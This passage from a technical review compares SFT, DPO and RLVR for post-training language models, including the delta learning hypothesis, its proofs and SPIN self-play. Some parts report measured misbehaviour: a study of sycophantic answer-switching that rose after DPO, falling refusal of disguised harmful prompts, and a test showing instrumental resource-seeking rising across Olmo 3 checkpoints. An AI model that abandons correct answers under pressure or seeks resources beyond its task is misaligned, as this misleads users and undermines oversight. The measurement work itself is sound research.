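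DPO may avoid some of this. The two Qwen models probably use similar phrasing, and phrasing that appears in both answers contributes to both $g_c$ and $g_r$, so its contributions partly cancel.

The prompts changed too. Mathematics and coding make up about 67% of the SFT data for the released 7B Think model, but only about 21% of the 200,000 pairs in the largest Think preference set. The largest single source of those pairs is WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. If the continued SFT run used a similar mixture, it shifted training from mostly mathematics and coding towards everyday requests, which would fit the large drops on LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024. DPO improved both scores, so the mixture did not prevent the model from learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

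Training settings could also explain much of the damage. The released 7B Think model used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, 625 times the $8\times10^{-8}$ used for DPO. The published hyperparameter tables don't cover the continued SFT run, but if it used a rate close to the original SFT rate, each update could have moved the model hundreds of times further than a DPO update. The run may also have been too short, because scores can fall before they rise, as they did in the runs by Ren and colleagues.

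*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the SFT learning rate matters. Lowering the rate improved the SFT models moderately. It also raised results after SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, by about five points for Llama 3 8B and six for Mistral, with the preference-training settings unchanged. The apparent benefit of preference training therefore depends partly on how well developers tuned SFT.

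The Olmo 3 team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and kept the checkpoints that did best on their evaluation suite. A fair control would give SFT the same search from the same checkpoint, including learning rates close to DPO's and more passes over the original SFT data. Two more runs would help identify the cause. The first would train on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to the new prompts. If this also hurt performance, the cause would be the prompts or the settings rather than Qwen3 32B's answers. The second would train on the student's own best answers to those prompts. If this improved performance, mismatched traces would be the most likely cause.

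### The same control in other studies

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, ran SFT on the chosen answers for a different purpose. They measured how often Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a version that answers without a long reasoning trace, abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 MMLU questions that the model answers correctly, followed each with one of 11 challenges, such as a demand to admit the mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

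The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on the same chosen answers, the rise was less than half as large. Six other contrastive methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO. The preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour, so the models cannot simply have copied it. Models evidently learn something from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers that they learn less strongly by imitating the chosen answers, though it may not be useful.

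Training on the chosen answers alone can also work better. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compares the methods on filling gaps in code, where a model must stop exactly where the gap ends. SFT on the chosen completions matched or beat ORPO, and DPO collapsed. The paper's explanation is that correct completions teach a model where to stop, while DPO can reward any departure from the rejected completion, including one that runs on too long.

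Pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B has not helped every student. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training OLMo 2 1B on pairs from these two models raised its average score by only 0.67 points, from 38.75. Other students gained less on average, and one student's average fell slightly. The Olmo 3 result may therefore depend on the student, the prompts or the use of long reasoning traces.

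### Reinforcement learning after SFT or DPO

If RLVR would achieve the same gains without DPO, DPO's advantage should disappear after RLVR. *Olmo 3* tested this by running 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the SFT and the DPO versions of the released 7B Think model. The averages below cover the same ten benchmarks as before, and each score comes from a single run.

| Training | Average | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
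|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

RLVR added 1.8 points directly after SFT and 1.4 after DPO, so it closed little of the gap between the two models. The model trained with all three stages finished 2.2 points ahead of the one that skipped DPO. About a third of that lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the ten tests. Without GPQA, the average lead is 1.6 points.

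RLVR replaced DPO on some benchmarks. It brought the SFT model almost to the DPO model's score on AIME 2025, and it raised IFEval to about the same level whether it started from the SFT model or the DPO model. RLVR did not improve AlpacaEval scores, and the DPO model kept its lead there. RLVR lowered the DPO model's scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench by more than one point each.

Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are, seems to be a poor guide to how well reinforcement learning will work from that model. Varied answers could give reinforcement learning more to select from, but the DPO model was the better start despite having lower entropy than the SFT model. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds entropy a poor guide when comparing SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student on text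 the student has written. RLVR stalled by step 100 when it started from SFT checkpoints but was still improving at step 260 when it started from distilled ones, although the two groups had similar ranges of initial entropy.

### Repeated attempts and new ability

*Olmo 3* also measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If DPO only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, the DPO model's lead over the SFT model should shrink as $k$ grows. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the DPO model stayed ahead up to $k=32$. *Olmo 3* concludes that DPO expanded what the model can reason through.

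This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Suppose the SFT model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and the DPO model in 2%. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 3% to 48%, although the SFT model could already produce the solution. In the idealised KL-regularised setting, preference training can only reweight answers that the SFT model can already produce. A rise in pass@32 shows that DPO made rare solutions much more common. To test for new ability, researchers would need far more attempts on problems that the SFT model almost never solves. They would also need to check how many attempts hit the token limit, because finishing more answers can raise pass@k by itself.

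Lambert, a co-author of *Olmo 3*, suggests in a post on its release that DPO probably helps the model settle on more stable reasoning strategies. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to write proofs that a computer can check. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, and each solved a few that the other did not (25 for DPO and 8 for SFT). The most consistent gains were in reliability and proof quality. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of verified correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points. These models already solved most of the problems, so there was less room for new solutions than on AIME.

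### Scores of the released models

The largest gains from DPO appear in the Instruct models.

| Model and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B Instruct, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| 7B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| 7B Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
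| 32B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B Think, AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 7B Think, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |

The benchmark results include no continued SFT run for the Instruct models, so it is unclear whether imitation had stalled before these gains. Different demonstrations might also have raised AlpacaEval scores, since adding WildChat conversations to the SFT data in an earlier test on an OLMo 2 model raised its score from 5.8 to 19.2. Some of the improvement in mathematics probably came from longer answers, because limiting the difference in length between paired answers lowered scores on MATH and AIME.

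GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons and had also chosen the better answers in about half of the Instruct preference pairs, which could inflate the win rate. But this does not explain most of the rise. In a development version, pairs built only from the two Qwen models, with no judge involved, raised the win rate from 23.8 to 46.1. Adding GPT-4.1's pairs raised it to 49.8.

The judged pairs worked well only after the team made the rejected answers worse. Newer answer models and a newer judge gave an average of 55.4 across nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from the older OLMo 2 preference data. The average rose to 57.4 when the team always included answers from weak models and rejected the worst answer. This fits the delta learning hypothesis, under which the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one. Combining these pairs with the Qwen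 pairs raised the average to 60.4.

The fall in the 32B Instruct model's safety score obscures two large changes, one for the worse and one for the better. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the model refused 83.5% of harmful prompts after SFT but only 51.5% after DPO. The share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. DPO seems to have made this model less likely to refuse in general. The 7B Instruct model's average safety score hardly changed.

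### Is the improvement a step?

A chart with one point after SFT and another after DPO will show a jump whenever DPO helps, however gradually the improvement came. "Step-like" should mean more than this. If $S_{\text{DPO}}(c)$ and $S_{\text{SFT}}(c)$ are the scores after the same extra amount of compute $c$ from one checkpoint, the useful quantity is

$$\Delta(c)=S_{\text{DPO}}(c)-S_{\text{SFT}}(c)$$

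A step would be a rapid rise in $\Delta$ soon after the two runs separate, caused by DPO improving and not by SFT deteriorating.

The same amount of compute covers fewer DPO pairs than SFT examples, because DPO processes two answers per prompt and also needs the reference model's probabilities for both. If a backward pass requires twice as much compute as a forward pass and all answers are equally long, one DPO pair requires as much compute as 8 forward passes over a single answer, while one SFT example requires as much as 3.

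In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) describe a "step-function" improvement from DPO after SFT saturates. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ChatGPT's answers to the Alpaca instructions, then trained it further on GPT-4's answers with either SFT or DPO. For DPO, they paired GPT-4's answers with rejected answers from an older InstructGPT model. The table gives win rates against the initial fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.

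| Further training | AlpacaEval | WizardLM test set |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 epoch | 65.1 | 71.3 |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| DPO, 1 epoch | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then DPO, 1 epoch | 77.3 | 80.6 |

On AlpacaEval, SFT had not plateaued. Going from one epoch to three added 7.7 points, or almost four per epoch, and the DPO epoch then added 4.5, which looks more like continued improvement at a similar rate than a jump. The WizardLM results better fit the idea that preference training helps after SFT has stalled, because the win rate fell with longer SFT and then rose by 16 points with DPO. That test has only 218 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points. These runs do not include a fourth epoch of SFT, which would have been the natural control.

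Xu and colleagues also found that one epoch took 4 hours with SFT and 12 hours with DPO, so three epochs of SFT took about as long as one of DPO. With training time matched this way, SFT scored 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 1.8 points higher on WizardLM, but neither difference is clearly larger than sampling error. In this experiment, the advantage came from running DPO after SFT rather than in place of it.

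As the number of preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 Instruct increased, AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stopped improving or declined, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving for longer. With 128 pairs per update, the AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic gains lasted roughly 600 to 800 updates. The preceding SFT stage took at least 3,400, so the rise would look steep on a chart of both stages and gradual on a chart of DPO alone. Selecting pairs carefully could make it steeper. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500.

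Scores at the end of a stage can also hide changes within it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints for signs of instrumental behaviour, such as seeking resources that would be useful for almost any goal. The rate was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of RLVR, but fell below the SFT level by the end of RLVR. The test has only 76 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but comparing only the SFT and final models would have missed the rise.

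## Why can comparing two weak answers improve a stronger model?

Preference training can improve a model using answers worse than its own, because it teaches the difference between two answers, while SFT teaches the model to copy one of them. Suppose a weak model sometimes shows its working and an even weaker one rarely does. A stronger model trained to prefer the first model's answers over the second's may learn to show its working more often than either. Several experiments find such gains, but the gains depend on how the two sets of answers differ.

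### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave this idea its name and its main tests. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of an answer, and let $M$ be the model to improve. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c)>\mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

- The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it harms $M$ or at best does not help.
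- Preference training on the pair makes $M$ better than the chosen answer.

The claim is only that some pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model, so a pair that fails to help does not refute it. The Olmo 3 team later used the method with chosen answers from a model stronger than the student, which is an easier case. Yao, Ding and colleagues had found earlier, in *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), that models trained to prefer less wrong answers to more wrong ones sometimes gave correct answers afterwards.

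A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain how this can happen. Suppose one model, $\pi_c$, writes all the chosen answers and another, $\pi_r$, independently writes all the rejected ones. Given two answers $a$ and $b$ in random order, the odds that $\pi_c$ wrote $a$ and $\pi_r$ wrote $b$, rather than the reverse, are $\pi_c(a)\pi_r(b)$ to $\pi_c(b)\pi_r(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained model's implied odds match these, which happens when

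$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore multiplies the student's own probabilities by a ratio that can be higher for good answers even if both teachers rarely give them. In this invented example, $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Student | Weak teacher ($\pi_c$) | Weaker teacher ($\pi_r$) | Ratio | Student after DPO |
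|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (quality 1) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 56.3% |
| Fair (0.5) | 40% | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 35.2% |
| Bad (0) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 8.5% |
| Average quality | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | | 0.74 |

Imitating the weak teacher perfectly would lower the student's average quality from 0.60 to 0.45. DPO instead raises it to 0.74, because the weak teacher gives good answers twice as often as the even weaker teacher.

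### Tests with a known limit on the chosen answers

Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with answers from many models, and removed answers from any model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B in Chatbot Arena. This left older systems such as Alpaca and Vicuna. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the original model with DPO on the pairs raised its average to 64.5. But a model with a low overall rating can write some excellent answers, so they designed two more tests with stricter limits.

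One test defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings when asked to include bold sections. The same model wrote answers with exact numbers of headings, which were checked automatically, and was then trained on about 16,000 examples.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
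|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings made the model write fewer headings, while DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two made it write far more. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it. The increase must therefore have come from preferring the answer with more headings, not from DPO itself or the text of the answers.

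81.1 headings is a great success by the test's definition of quality but a failure as writing. In one sample that Geng and colleagues published, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. Every chosen answer in the training pairs had three headings and every rejected answer had two, so the pairs contained no examples of too many. This also made the ratio in the DPO formula infinite for one group and zero for the other, and the loss could keep falling as the model separated them further. The same could happen with length, detail or a confident tone, which may improve an answer only up to a point.

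The result also limits where a theorem by Pan and colleagues applies. They proved that DPO cannot change the probability of a good answer missing from the data. The theorem can hold only if training on one answer does not affect any others, but here the model learned to write answers far outside the range of its training data.

The other test compared answers on general quality. Geng and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, then trained the 8B model on these pairs. The 8B model's own answers cannot be better than what it can already write, so any gain has to come from the comparison.

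| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small and could partly be noise, although scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by GSM8K accuracy alone, so they did not tune the runs to the other seven benchmarks. They also tried SFT learning rates as low as $10^{-7}$, within the range they used for DPO. A large difference in learning rates is therefore less likely to explain the gain here than in the Olmo 3 comparison between SFT and DPO.

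### Weak pairs in a full training recipe

For a larger test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tülu team had trained its 8B SFT model on preference pairs for about 271,000 prompts, with answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but generated new pairs from two small models, always treating the answer from the larger of the two as the better one.

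| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models worked as well as the original preference data. Their 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers searched over learning rates, dataset sizes and five random seeds to find their best model, although the Tülu team had also picked the best of several seeds. The same recipe matched the original data on another model, OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 55.0 with the weak models' pairs and 54.8 with the original data. Replacing DPO with SimPO still raised Tülu's average to 62.4.

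The best result is a less clean test of the hypothesis than the averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with Tülu overall but better on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. About 85% of Tülu's total improvement came on those seven benchmarks, where the chosen answers may have been worth imitating.

The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B give cleaner evidence. The 1.5B model scored below Tülu on nine of the eleven benchmarks, yet training on the pairs improved Tülu on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, for instance, the 1.5B model scored 66.2, while Tülu rose from 76.0 to 79.8. The average gain over the nine benchmarks was 1.7 points, much less than the 6.2 from the best pairs, but imitation of a weaker model would not easily explain it.

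The two answers in each pair of the best dataset differ in several ways. In one pair, which asks how many cupcakes remain after everyone in a class has had one, the 1.5B model leaves out the teacher and the aide, while the 3B model gets the answer right. In other pairs, the 3B model gives more detail, or explains its reasoning where the 1.5B model replies only "Yes". Length alone can't explain the gains, since the rejected answers were slightly longer on average.

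The larger model's answer isn't always better, but assuming it was gave labels accurate enough for training. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average score (62.9, compared with 63.4). If the other 19.5% of pairs were mislabeled and every pair had an equally strong effect on the model, the net effect would still be in the right direction and 61% as strong as if every label were correct.

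### Teacher strength and the size of the gap

Geng and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the quality gap between paired answers from the effect of the chosen answers' own quality. They made a preference dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5. A dataset's quality delta is the difference between its two models' average ratings.

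Tülu's scores rose with the quality delta up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Both the original Tülu 3 pairs and the best weak pairs were past this point, which may be why they worked equally well. The 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs helped less than expected from their delta. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the 1.5B model was so much weaker than Tülu.

SFT improved Tülu only when the teacher, the model that wrote the chosen answers, was stronger than Tülu itself, and the gain kept growing with the teacher's strength. DPO also improved Tülu when the teacher was weaker, but once the teacher was about as good as Tülu, a stronger one added little. DPO with the 3B model as teacher improved Tülu more than SFT with the 72B model as teacher.

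This comparison favours DPO in two ways. Tülu had already gone through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to gain from more imitation. The DPO curve also uses only the best dataset for each teacher, and the 1.5B teacher had one dataset while the 72B teacher had six. This selection should make the curve rise more steeply for stronger teachers, so it probably didn't cause the levelling off.

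Two of the 21 datasets, which paired answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model, made Tülu worse than it had been before DPO. During training, Tülu became less likely to give either answer in the pair, and Geng and colleagues think it may have learned to avoid good behaviour that both answers shared. Another possible reason comes from the DPO formula. If two strong teachers give good answers almost equally often, their probability ratio will mostly reflect other differences, such as wording and format.

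Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. The scores below come from their experiments with UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model's scores have no natural unit, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

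| What changed | What stayed the same | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, from second-worst to best | Rejected answer (worst) | 25.8 → 36.5 |
| Rejected answer, from second-best to worst | Chosen answer (best) | 33.6 → 36.5 |
| Average quality of chosen answers, from −5.15 to −2.98 | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Gap, from 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen answers | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answer while keeping the same rejected one also widens the gap, so the last two rows are the most informative. They are strong evidence that better chosen answers can matter more than a larger gap, at least on AlpacaEval. The effect was smaller on MMLU and GSM8K, where better chosen answers with the same gap raised scores by 3.0 and 0.7 points, so it would be less visible in an average over many benchmarks, which is what Geng and colleagues used.

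The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Tülu scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO, so even training it to prefer the second-worst answer to the worst doubled its score. Both studies found that widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers helps little once the gap is large enough. They disagree about how much a model can improve when the chosen answers are weak. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers effectively limits the trained model, but in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.1. The 3B model itself scored 17.8, so its own performance did not limit Tülu's.

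Strong chosen answers also reduce DPO's advantage over SFT. When Pan and colleagues ran SFT on their best UltraFeedback answers, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 35.8, almost as high as the 36.5 from DPO. On IFEval, however, the model scored 74.1 after SFT, about the same as before, and 77.4 after DPO.

*Decomposing the Delta* extends the comparison to long reasoning traces. An 8B student got worse at mathematics after SFT on a 7B model's traces, but improved after DPO that preferred those traces to a 3B model's. It improved about as much as it did after DPO on DeepSeek-R1's traces, even though an automatic check had sorted those into correct and incorrect ones. As stronger models were used to write the chosen traces, mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores kept rising. The point at which a better teacher stops helping may therefore depend on the task.

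### A proof for logistic regression

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its true label is 1 or 0 depending on which side of a plane it falls. A unit vector $\theta^*$ defines that plane, and the student $\theta_0$ and the teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are vectors that define their own planes. The alignment $\alpha$ of a model is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so an alignment of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

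Both teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label by minimising

$$-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

In logistic regression, the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to label 1. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels $p$, so each example moves the student by an amount proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. If the teachers agree, nothing happens. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

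$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

This is towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however weak both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training starts by improving the student if

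$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,s>0$$

where $s$ measures how far the error part of $v$ points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

A student with an alignment of 0.6 is 70.5% accurate, while teachers with alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 are 59.7% and 53.2% accurate. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, then $s=0$ and $\kappa=0.2\times0.64=0.128$, which is positive, so the student improves even though both teachers are less accurate.

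Errors the student shares with the better teacher can reverse this. In the same example, $\kappa$ becomes negative once $s$ exceeds 0.213. If the weaker teacher's errors are still unrelated to the student's, this happens when the correlation between the better teacher's errors and the student's reaches about 0.28. Errors the student shares with the rejected teacher have the opposite effect, because training pushes the student away from them.

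Random errors in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $s$ is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy help a student with 80% accuracy.

A positive $\kappa$ guarantees improvement only at first. Suppose the teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, and the student moves a distance of $\lambda$ times $v$. Its alignment is then

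$$\frac{0.6+0.2\lambda}{\sqrt{(0.6+0.2\lambda)^2+0.64+1.9\lambda^2}}$$

It peaks at 0.607 when $\lambda$ is about 0.11, where accuracy has risen only from 70.5% to 70.8%. The gain is gone by $\lambda=0.23$, and accuracy falls towards 54.6% if training continues indefinitely. The theorem therefore holds only if training stops in time. The bold headings show a related danger in a real model, which training pushed much too far in a useful direction.

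The same geometry suggests two ways to train a better student from weak teachers. The first is to use teachers that make similar errors, because shared errors cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. This may be one advantage of using two models from the same family. If the errors of the teachers in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the student's accuracy could reach 72.9%. The second is to average the directions from several unrelated pairs, which would also reduce the error part. With three pairs like the one in the example, the student's best possible accuracy rises to 71.3%.

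Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found that combining pairs can help in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from three model families, such as Qwen3 4B over 1.7B, and stored each result as a small set of added weights. Merging the three sets raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. But training on several datasets together produced a worse model than training on the best single pair. In the logistic-regression setting, training on a mixture would average the directions, so the theorem does not predict this failure.

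The theorem also assumes only two labels, so making one less likely makes the other more likely, whereas a language model that becomes less likely to give a rejected answer can shift that probability to any other answer, including a worse one. Unlike the DPO loss, the loss in the proof has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the model learns a pair. Treating models' errors as random is optimistic, because real models train on much of the same web text and may share many errors. The proof also doesn't explain why gains would stop at a particular quality delta, as Tülu's did at about 0.55.

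### When the pairs teach the wrong difference

Two models differ in style as well as quality, and a student can learn either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* makes this precise. Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers shows some feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the other model shows it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

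$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

Suppose every pair compares the same two models, and the model whose answers are always preferred uses lists in 80% of them, while the other uses lists in 30%. Choosing the answer with a list, and guessing when both or neither has one, then picks the preferred answer 75% of the time, although lists may have nothing to do with quality. More pairs from the same two models will not reduce this bias. If the answers come from many models, the one that uses more lists will sometimes write the rejected answer, which weakens the link between lists and preference.

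Formatting can almost identify which model wrote an answer. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and answer markers separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. Training on pairs from just two models also helped much less than training on judge-ranked answers from many models. The table shows average gains in points over seven benchmarks.

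| Student | Many models, ranked by a judge | Two models (average of five pairings) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Without a judge, using answers from nine models helped three of the four students more than using answers from two, which fits the explanation based on style. But the nine models were also ranked by benchmark scores instead of size, so variety was not the only change.

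These results conflict with the success of the two-model pairs on Tülu and OLMo 2 7B, and the reason is unclear. Most of the students here were finished chat models, which may have had less left to learn than an SFT checkpoint, but that doesn't explain why OLMo 2 1B, which had gone through only SFT, also gained almost nothing. Another possible reason is that *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* discarded answers that reached the length limit, while some of the rejected answers that Geng and colleagues used seem to repeat themselves until they reach it. Learning to avoid such answers could account for part of Tülu's gain.

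Preference pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answer is incorrect. *Decomposing the Delta* paired mathematics solutions from a single 4B model and trained an 8B student on every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones also raised it. The paper attributes this to the student learning more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. However, if the gains came entirely from the intended difference between the preferred and rejected solutions, the reversed pairs should not have helped. A run with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain comes from DPO on these solutions regardless of which one is preferred.

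A larger model can also be worse in some respects, and the student may learn those weaknesses too. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After DPO on their answers, Tülu's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student learned this difference along with the useful ones. That explanation is incomplete, because the Llama pairs also lowered Tülu's score, to 82.0, even though the 3B Llama model resists better than the 1B model. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

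## What is gained by training on the model's own answers?

A model's own answers contain the mistakes it still makes, so training on them can correct faults that a fixed set of demonstrations never covers. This training can improve the model even without new demonstrations or a judge, though later experiments cast doubt on whether ordinary SFT had stalled in that case. The evidence for gains is stronger when a judge or a better model responds to the model's answers.

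### Self-play on old demonstrations

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe a way to reuse demonstrations that a model has already learned from. Their method, SPIN, works in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes answers to prompts from the SFT dataset. Training then treats each original demonstration $y$ as the chosen answer and the model's own answer $y'$ as the rejected one, and minimises

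$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. SPIN treats the demonstration as the better answer, so nobody has to compare the two. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round, and these should be harder to tell from the demonstrations.

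Chen and colleagues started from a Zephyr checkpoint, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations. An OpenAI model wrote the conversations, although Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human-annotated. SPIN used 50,000 of the prompts. The table gives scores on three of the six benchmarks and the average over all six.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average |
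|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
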